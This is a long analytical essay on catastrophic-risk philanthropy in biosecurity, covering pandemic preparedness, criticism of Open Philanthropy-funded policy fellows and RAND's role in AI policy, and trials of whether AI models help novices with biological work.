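A stockpile's everyday benefit depends on who can use it. Masks kept sealed for power station workers until civilisation is in danger will do nothing in most years. A health service could instead have its hospitals use the oldest masks and replace them with new ones, which would also teach staff to wear them properly. At the price Snyder-Beattie budgets for, a million masks for health workers in poor countries would cost under $17 million before shipping and training. That is about a tenth of the money his team had directed in 2026 by September.

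### Sequencing-based detection

The two sides agree most on detection. Like Snyder-Beattie, Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, dislikes preparing for one listed pathogen at a time. In *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026), she argues that tests for the Bundibugyo virus existed but gaps in the wider system delayed recognition of the outbreak. She calls for tests that cover whole families of viruses, more regional sequencing and steady funding between epidemics. She writes that if the world struggles to deploy tests for a known virus, it is unlikely to cope with a new one.

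However, a system designed for the worst case could miss the start of an ordinary epidemic. Snyder-Beattie wants an alarm by the time about one person in 1,000 has been infected, which could be early enough for a fast airborne virus. Several million people live in Ituri, the Congolese province at the centre of the epidemic, so the 250 suspected cases at the time of confirmation were fewer than one in 10,000 residents. Doctors and laboratories there needed to detect the outbreak well before it reached one person in 1,000.

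The best place to look for pathogens may also differ. Sewage sequencing works where many people share a sewer system, while a rural clinic is more likely to need a quick test and a laboratory that can sequence a patient's sample. By June, two testing facilities were operating in or near the epicentre, but *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (Lambert, 2026) reported that they might not keep up with the disease. After testing, people still have to trace contacts and treat patients.

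Coefficient Giving placed sequencing-based detection and rapid diagnostics outside its core priorities in 2026, which is awkward given how useful detection could be to both sides. Its staff might reply that other funders can pay for them. The OpenAI Foundation's large grant to SecureBio supports that reply for the United States, but it doesn't help much in Congo.

### Access to vaccines

Vaccines have the least overlap if one looks only at the finished product. A Bundibugyo vaccine could save many lives in Congo but would do nothing against most engineered pathogens.

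The means of making and testing vaccines are more widely useful. CEPI and its partners aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The DRC declared its outbreak on 15 May, and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first trial participants received a vaccine made for this virus, which was not yet approved, on 30 November, 199 days later. The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India developed the vaccine. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports that doses of a second candidate, an mRNA vaccine from Moderna, have also reached the country.

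A Congolese research institute leads the trial with the University of Antwerp, and the country's health ministry chairs its steering committee, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The staff, the agreements with regulators and the experience of running a trial in a conflict zone could be useful against an engineered disease, as could more factories in Africa. But someone still has to find the outbreak first. Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, notes in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days begin only after the threat has been detected and characterised.

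### What could change minds

Sceptics of engineered threats should worry more if small teams without expert training could use current AI models to complete a long, difficult but harmless laboratory project. It would be stronger evidence if real plotters had used AI to overcome their practical problems. Catastrophic-risk donors should worry less about amateurs if untrained teams kept failing at such projects as models improved, though that would be little evidence about the risk from experts or states.

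Evidence on overlap would be easier to collect. A few hospitals could use reusable respirators for a year and record whether staff wore them and how many infections they prevented. Regional laboratories could sequence samples from patients with unexplained fevers, and researchers could compare how soon the laboratories and local doctors recognised each outbreak. Catastrophic-risk donors would have a strong reason to fund more general laboratories and health workers if these reliably caught new diseases early. If masks and other worst-case defences also cut infections in ordinary years, health ministries would have a reason to buy them without first agreeing on the chance of an engineered pandemic.

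## The Washington backlash against donor-funded policy work

Critics in Washington object to the influence that comes with catastrophic-risk donors' money, while public health specialists mostly object to how those donors rank dangers. The Washington criticism became prominent in October 2023, when Congress and the White House were both working on rules for AI. Many of the early critics were researchers who study bias, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Republican politicians took up the subject in 2024, largely for different reasons.

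### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Bordelon, 2023). Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own organisation to pay the fellows.

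Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to develop AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. The fellow in the office of Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, worked on biosecurity. Young's spokesperson said the fellow had little to do with AI policy and was focused on Young's work on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Other current or former fellows were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees that handle AI. At least two attended a closed Senate forum in September 2023, where senators met the heads of technology companies.

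Outside groups have long paid for government staff. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. According to Politico, the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and non-profits lend people to the government. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, according to a July letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). That makes the assignments hard for outsiders to count.

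The lending organisation doesn't always bear the cost. Ben Buchanan of CSET joined the Biden White House under the same law. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found from official records that Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month. His assignment raised questions about whose ideas he brought with him, but no donor was paying his salary.

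### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, describe how they protected it, and report the results of safety tests, including any on whether it made biological weapons easier for terrorists to develop. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

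The order also commissioned two studies. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess how people might misuse AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the National Academies were to examine how AI could raise or lower biological risk. The White House science office (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework for synthesis screening. Agencies that fund life science would then require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed it. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on time.

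In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarised the report in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on the order's fourth section, which contains most of the biological provisions. A RAND spokesperson acknowledged a smaller role, saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Matheny had told an internal meeting shortly before Biden signed the order that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action".

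The best public evidence of what RAND wanted is *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), the Senate testimony its senior information scientist Jeff Alstott gave six weeks before the order. He made six proposals.

| Alstott's proposal | Nearest provision in the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large AI computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for large training runs | Owners report where the clusters are and how powerful they are; identity checks cover foreign customers |
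| Developers of models above about 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones could wait for release until developers fix them | Developers report their safety test results; the reporting rules include no power to delay a release |
| Companies and government get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None in the order's safety section |
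| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Customer checks form part of the screening framework, which applies through federal research grants |
| Sellers screen orders above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length set in the order |

Cruz wrote that the order captured all six proposals. The order covered most of the same subjects, but usually in a weaker form. The gap is wide on screening, where Alstott wanted a rule for every seller and the order set a condition on federal grants. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* pointed out that such a condition would reach most biological research but miss a lone attacker who had no grant.

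The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the strongest sign of RAND's influence, because two groups would be unlikely to choose the same number independently. But Alstott had worked on technology policy in the White House, so the figure may have come from discussions there. His testimony doesn't mention the lower threshold for biological models or either of the two studies. Synthesis screening was also much older than RAND's AI work. The government had issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and CSET noted that experts had been recommending a requirement for nearly two decades.

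Brendan Bordelon, who wrote Politico's reports, had obtained a recording of a staff meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that it wasn't unusual for former officials at a think tank to advise the government they had just left. He thought the bigger issue was their link to effective altruism, together with money from a foundation that supported the movement. RAND said the money didn't affect its recommendations.

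### The House letter to NIST

Biden's plans also gave a large role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with a small budget, which was to set up an AI Safety Institute. Six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST on 14 December 2023 about research grants it was planning.

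They objected mainly to the procedure. On 2 November NIST officials had told committee staff that they intended to fund two outside groups, with no sign of a competition or a public notice. The officials then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The letter named neither group, but two people with knowledge of the matter told Politico that one was RAND (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision.

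The lawmakers also criticised the quality of AI safety research, saying that groups in the field often "fail to provide evidence of their claims". Their footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had skipped academic peer review. In an updated version of the article, RAND said the committee had misrepresented the report, which had been peer reviewed as part of RAND's usual quality checks. Both could be right. A think tank's review of its own report can be demanding, but it differs from a journal's review because the think tank chooses the reviewers of its own work.

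### Cruz's inquiries in 2024

In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, agencies said they had completed the work that the order required of them by April, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz wanted to know whether, as he suspected, staff on outside salaries had done the rest. His letter to the Commerce Department named Moskovitz and cited a press report that he was paying for fellows there, at the Pentagon and at the National Security Council.

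In his September letter to RAND, Cruz went further and asked for a full account of RAND's role in the order and the names of everyone there who had worked on it. He was mainly worried about free speech, and argued that the government would use AI safety rules to control what models could tell people. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI a grant, but most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

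Late in 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. He believed that the centre's contacts with officials and comments on proposed rules obliged it to register as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). By then he was objecting to European regulation as much as to any donor.

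### The charges and the replies

The critics made several different accusations, often in the same article or letter. Some have much better evidence than others.

#### Hidden sponsorship

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices or select them for their belief in long-term AI risks.

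However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised "ideological diversity" and said candidates didn't need any particular worldview. Horizon's later page about the fellowship left out the passage.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the Politico report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That overstates the secrecy, because Horizon's website listed its fellows and where they worked. The amount of funding was harder to find out. Levine declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023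 alone, about four times the original grant.

#### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on any subject in which their funder has a policy interest. He was especially concerned about Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies. Levine called the idea that the funder or its grantees were motivated by money "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

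These replies address financial motives but not Stretton's broader point. A donor with no financial stake can still strongly want a particular law, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to do more about catastrophic risks. Stretton's rule would also be hard to apply only to Horizon, since a scientific society that pays for fellows usually has views on science policy.

#### Crowding out present harms

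Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. If it used that chance on hypothetical disasters, he worried, people whom AI systems already treat unfairly would get nothing. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu found the lobbying lopsided and wondered why the groups that warned him about catastrophe so rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition.

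RAND replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy didn't particularly share its concerns, and CSET pointed to its researchers' work on harms AI was already causing.

Biden's order also dealt with deepfakes and consumer protection, which is some evidence that the network's priorities had not completely crowded out other subjects. Cruz accused the same network of using safety as a cover for policing misinformation, and complained that the British centre listed "inequality" among AI's risks. These were close to the subjects that critics on the left thought the network was pushing aside.

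#### Exaggerated biological risk

Several biosecurity researchers told Politico that the evidence for AI-enabled weapons was thin. One said Washington had "skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, dismissed a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers, saying anyone could have found the same information with Google.

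The critics had a good case in 2023. Alstott told the Senate that existing models could already help non-state groups carry out attacks that would cause pandemics, but his written testimony cites no experiment that showed it. Berger answered that nobody can have much data about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and that people had called his organisation's pandemic work speculative before COVID-19. This is a reasonable argument for studying the danger, but a weaker defence of telling senators that existing models already pose it.

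Zhang and colleagues have since found that AI helped novices with computer-based work far more than the internet alone did, which answers Raji's objection for that kind of work. The critics' doubts about laboratory work have held up better, because the trial by Hong and colleagues had an unclear result.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, alleged that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to emphasise catastrophic risks to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before the first grant, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. That doesn't fully answer her allegation, because a catastrophe can kill millions without threatening humanity's existence, and the centre's plans for its 2017 grant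 did include work on such catastrophes.

#### Rules that favour large AI companies

In April 2023 Alstott sent a plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations funded by the founder of eBay. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said he asked this because the plan wasn't final. Raji argued that only a few companies could afford to comply with a licensing system, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

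Levine thought the opposite, saying that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them and leave smaller developers alone. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also spoken against licensing, because it "looks like picking winners". But Robin Hanson, an economist who used to be an effective altruist, said many people in the movement do think a few closely watched companies would be safer than many. People who believe this could support a rule that helps large companies without wanting to make them richer.

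Biden's order created no licences, so it didn't settle the argument. Its main reporting threshold was also, by Alstott's account, several times higher than any existing model had reached, so the order initially placed little burden on small companies.

### Influence and control

People with Open Philanthropy funding had access to lawmakers and officials, and some gave them detailed proposals. That doesn't show that the funder controlled their conclusions. Neither Politico's October report nor the records that the Washington Examiner obtained contain an instruction from Open Philanthropy about what to recommend. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy's money often came with few conditions beyond a subject to focus on.

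He was more worried about a "chilling effect", in which people who doubted the catastrophic risks were reluctant to criticise such a large funder on the record. Two of the biosecurity researchers in his later article asked for anonymity because groups linked to effective altruism funded their organisations. Their requests fit his account, but because they are anonymous, readers can't check whether they had other reasons for their views. Raji, Connell and Venkatasubramanian criticised the network under their own names.

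Open Philanthropy's discretionary gift to Matheny suggests that it had little need to give orders. A funder that chooses people whose judgement it already trusts can expect to like much of what they recommend. The Washington Examiner made a similar point in 2026, noting that donors often support people who already agree with them and that this can still amplify the donors' preferences.

Organisations with the same funder also disagreed in public. Alstott warned that models could already help cause a pandemic, but CSET wrote that AI's effect on biological risk was "still unclear". The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow in October 2023 and wrote its critical letter to NIST two months later. Neither example rules out influence, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in the network repeats the donor's view.

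Access to a congressional office is weak evidence of influence, as Young's office illustrates. A biosecurity fellow there worked mainly on the biotechnology commission, whose final report later supported gene synthesis screening, as Open Philanthropy would have wanted. But screening already had wide support, and the public record doesn't show what the fellow contributed. Drafts with names attached and the recollections of staff who attended the meetings would help settle such cases.

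### After the change of administration

Attacks on the network continued after President Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025, and increasingly concerned exports of advanced chips to China. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner described Horizon fellows as a "small army" and noted that some had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. By the newspaper's count, though, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Horizon said that the host offices directed the fellows' work and that its many donors had a range of political views.

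The Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026, reporting on records of Buchanan's appointment. Matheny had arranged the appointment when both were moving from CSET to the White House or already worked there. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts.

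By September 2026, the Trump administration itself was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. In May, however, Fortune (2026) had reported that Trump's advisers were close to adopting many of the Biden-era AI policies they had criticised.

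Disclosure has only partly improved. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. RAND publishes its revenue by type of source and names those who commission substantial projects. Its *How We're Funded* reports total revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, about 71% of it from the federal government and 7% from foundations. Those totals don't show how much any single centre inside RAND relies on one donor.

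### The biosecurity policy that survived

Synthesis screening kept supporters in both parties, but the status of the federal requirement became uncertain. Repealing Biden's order did not immediately remove the framework written under it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) noted that the framework was still on a government website in May 2025 and that research agencies had already issued documents implementing it.

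On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis. They missed the deadline, and according to Legis1 (2026), a legislation-tracking service, there was still no replacement in July 2026, almost a year later. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, tells visitors to wait for a new version.

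Analysts disagree about how to read this. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* credits the Trump administration with speeding up progress towards stronger screening. RAND's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the May 2025 order overrode the existing requirements and left the next steps uncertain. The administration's stated aims support the first view, but the missed deadline is a good reason to prefer the second.

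According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, Trump's AI Action Plan and his administration's research priorities for 2027 both include screening. The group's briefing, ARI (2026), also describes a letter in which five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress urged the White House to make screening mandatory. NIST's AI work has also continued since Biden left office. Its AI Safety Institute continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in April 2026 House members asked for full funding for NIST in a letter published by ARI (2026).

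In June 2026 the heads of major AI companies joined life scientists, former White House officials and some AI sceptics in asking Congress to make screening mandatory and require sellers to keep records of their orders. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) called mandatory screening a rare point of consensus. Such a law would cover buyers without federal grants, whom Biden's order had missed, and would be harder for the next president to undo than an executive order.

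## Whether funding shaped what researchers study and conclude

Money can shape research in several ways that leave different evidence, though the Washington critics often treated influence as a single thing. A donor can choose which questions people study and who studies them. It can also reward conclusions it likes when renewing grants. Researchers who depend on a donor's money, or hope to get it, may keep their criticism to themselves.

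| How money could shape research | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Work on a subject grows soon after the donor asks for it, mainly among the donor's grantees | The work came first, or researchers with other funders took it up just as fast |
| Choosing people | Successful applicants shared the donor's views more often than equally qualified people it rejected | Sizeable grants to known sceptics |
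| Rewarding conclusions | Grantees report more danger than others who use similar methods, or lose money after a reassuring result | Grantees publish reassuring results and keep their funding |
| Discouraging criticism | Researchers voice doubts only anonymously, or critics lose grants | Grantees criticise the donor openly and keep their funding |

Grantmakers are supposed to choose which questions and people to fund, so signs that they have done so are not evidence of wrongdoing. These signs still matter because when one donor makes most of the choices, a whole field can neglect topics that donor considers unimportant.

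### What the funder asked for

In May 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published a call by Damon Binder and Andrew Snyder-Beattie inviting researchers to help estimate the likelihood of a biological catastrophe. They wanted to know whether states or terrorists posed the bigger risk, and whether accidents were more dangerous than attacks. Their suggested projects included databases of terrorist attacks, estimates of what past weapons programmes had spent, and studies of how often state secrets leak. Open Philanthropy said the answers would help it decide how highly to rank biosecurity against other causes.

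A donor that only wanted support for a view it already held had little reason to ask for estimates based on historical rates, since low ones would have weakened the case for its programme. But nobody can tell from historical rates what AI might change. The biosecurity team's spending has since grown fivefold in two years, largely because of AI, and a reassuring historical estimate would probably not have prevented that.

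The 2026 call for proposals leans more towards finding danger. The "rule-in" tests it favours can establish that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. This is sensible for warning of danger, but if most of the money went to such tests, the published record would contain warnings and inconclusive results with very little reassurance. The call also includes some questions that could be answered either way, such as whether particular biological datasets limit what AI models can do.

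Judging by the dates, researchers don't always follow the donor's lead. Coefficient Giving described the expert tests it wanted as similar to recent studies of novices, so at least some of those studies came first. In METR (2026), a post for an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues wrote that the trial arose because AI systems had begun to beat biology experts on written tests, and nobody knew whether that would help a beginner in a laboratory.

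### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*. They warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe. The lead author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself. Her co-authors included two Nobel laureates, as well as Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center and Kevin Esvelt, a co-founder of SecureBio. Open Philanthropy had given large grants to both organisations.

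Coefficient Giving has also paid for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with scientists around the world to coordinate a response. By 2026 Coefficient Giving listed mirror bacteria among the biggest threats it wanted to address. In its call, it suggested international talks, training programmes and better ways to explain the risk to the public. None of its examples would test whether the danger is as great as the 38 scientists thought.

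The donor's money has clearly helped to keep the subject on the agenda. It is much harder to argue that the money determined the conclusion, because Adamala turned against a line of research she had been working on, and scientists of her standing usually have other sources of support. How much funding influenced the choice of question depends on who first proposed the review, who invited the signatories, and whether they also approached people likely to disagree. We can't learn this from the list of signatories, even when some of them are grantees.

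### A critique of the footnotes

The most detailed accusation of bias came in 2023 from a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release for anyone to download.

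1a3orn judged this evidence by two standards: a language model adds to the danger only if it gives people information they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and only if lacking that information is a real obstacle, because a model that removes a trivial part of the difficulty adds only a trivial amount of risk.

By those standards the citations were weak. Some led to statements from Anthropic that gave conclusions but no data. Others led back to an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers had no comparison group using only the internet, so they couldn't show that the chatbots had added anything. A follow-up experiment, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked one.

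The documents' funding also overlapped. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the centre that published the policy paper. It had also supported Helena, which produced another of the cited documents, and had given $77,000 to a fourth document's author. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know the answer and funded experiments that, through an oversight, couldn't provide it. Or it might have wanted papers to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn added that the truth could be somewhere in between.

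Several people who replied accepted much of the criticism. One researcher who worked on the follow-up experiment agreed that a comparison group would have made it considerably more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it, and was mainly worried about future models. Others pointed out that the policy paper did not recommend banning existing open models, and that it said in a footnote that it was not claiming those models were already too risky.

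A SecureBio employee said the evidence was also thin because researchers hold back some of what they know, since publishing it could help an attacker. 1a3orn replied that people who use secret information to argue for new laws must be beyond reproach in the reasoning they do publish. This is a problem for the whole field, because secrecy, even if justified, prevents outsiders from catching honest mistakes.

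One commenter who had spent 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the funder had requested. Commenters also noted that Open Philanthropy had supported the Future of Humanity Institute. 1a3orn had cited work by a researcher there for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

1a3orn was right about the missing comparison groups, but 1a3orn's argument about funding is weaker because it also lacks a comparison. 1a3orn examined one policy paper and did not check whether papers with other funders used their sources any better, so readers cannot tell from the critique whether Open Philanthropy's grantees were unusually careless.

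### RAND's red-team study

RAND had already begun an experiment with the comparison group that critics wanted. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the results that January in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, formed 15 teams of three. Each team played a group of attackers in one of four fictional scenarios and wrote a plan. Four teams, the comparison group, had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

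Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9, once for whether the biology could work and once for whether the operation could. Because an attack needs both parts to succeed, RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root. A plan with a 9 and a 1 scored 3, rather than the 5 it would have received from an ordinary average.

The teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan such an attack. However, the comparison group had only four teams, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers thought differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a chatbot.

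RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Matthew Walsh (2024) thought this might be too reassuring because RAND's study tested only the ability to write a plan.

Mouton and colleagues say their report was funded by "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", without naming a donor. Open Philanthropy had made its large biosecurity gift to RAND the year before. The researchers also thank Jason Matheny, whom Open Philanthropy had given money to spend at his discretion, for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks. This is fairly good evidence that people close to Open Philanthropy helped to choose the subject, though the study's result is evidence against their having chosen the conclusion too.

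### Trials with novices

The laboratory trial and the computer study of novices both came out in February 2026.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 45 researchers in 15 teams, planning only | Internet with or without a chatbot | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet with or without AI models | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it finished the core tasks |
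| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices working at computers | Internet with or without AI models | Accuracy of over 17% with AI and about 5% without it |

The computer study is the one that supports the more worried view. Its best-known figure, that AI made novices about four times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. Zhang and colleagues estimated that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, closer to three and a half times. That is still a large gain, though novices with AI got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. On one set of long virology questions, AI made no clear difference.

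The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, built on an older computer fortune, helped pay for the laboratory trial, along with the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues took several precautions that limit the influence of funders and of the researchers themselves. They registered their main measure of success before starting. An independent statistician assigned participants at random, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which.

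The result surprised almost everyone involved. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the others would finish the core tasks. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Finishing was also a crude measure. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of people with AI grew cells, compared with 63% of those without it. The trial therefore gives some support to both sides, because AI helped beginners get further but did not clearly help more of them finish.

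The specialists' forecasts were too optimistic mostly because they underestimated how hard laboratory work is for beginners, rather than because they exaggerated what AI can do. People without AI also succeeded far less often than the specialists had expected. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments too, where biosecurity donors have no role.

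### Whether null results answer the charge of bias

A published null result from a funded group is some evidence against bias, and it is stronger evidence if a biased group could easily have withheld it. Suppose, for illustration, that neutral researchers publish 90% of their null results and researchers who lean towards alarm publish 50%. Someone who initially thought a group was 50% likely to be biased would lower that to about 36% after it published one null result, and to about 24% after two.

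In practice the shift should be smaller. RAND had described its study in a report the year before, and Hong and colleagues had registered theirs, so people would have noticed if either had never been published. Even a group that leaned towards alarm would therefore probably have published its results.

A worried donor could also accept both results fairly easily, because they concerned models that were already out of date. Mouton and colleagues recommended watching future models closely, so there was still a case for more research. RAND had its own reason to welcome a reassuring finding in January 2024, a month after members of Congress had accused AI safety researchers of failing to support their claims.

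Open Philanthropy gave RAND more money later in 2024 and again in 2025. At least in this case, a reassuring result did not end the funding, although the 2025 gift was for work on emerging technology in general.

RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey have since reached a more worrying conclusion, in their 2025 paper that played down tacit knowledge as a barrier. They assessed newer models and did not compare groups of people with and without AI, so the change could reflect better AI, a different method or the views of different researchers. It doesn't fit well with the idea that RAND has a fixed position.

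#### A second look at the laboratory trial

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the records of the laboratory trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with Jon Sanders, 2026). They concentrated on a task that began with choosing materials, a step participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials. But many had ordered several options, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 completed the task.

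The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that bad advice from the models partly explained the disappointing result, and that later trials could show a bigger effect because 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The correction looks sound, and it builds on Hong and colleagues' own finding that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. But the 41% comes from people who had already got the difficult choice right, and they may have been more capable than the rest. It also doesn't measure how people without AI would have done at the same stage.

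SecureBio and RAND have both received large sums from Open Philanthropy, and their reanalysis argued that a reassuring result should reassure people less. Nine days before it came out, SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) had already argued that inexperience in the laboratory offers weak protection. None of this makes them wrong, but their balance could be tested by seeing whether they examine alarming results just as closely, for example by checking how much of the gain in the computer study would hold outside a set of test questions.

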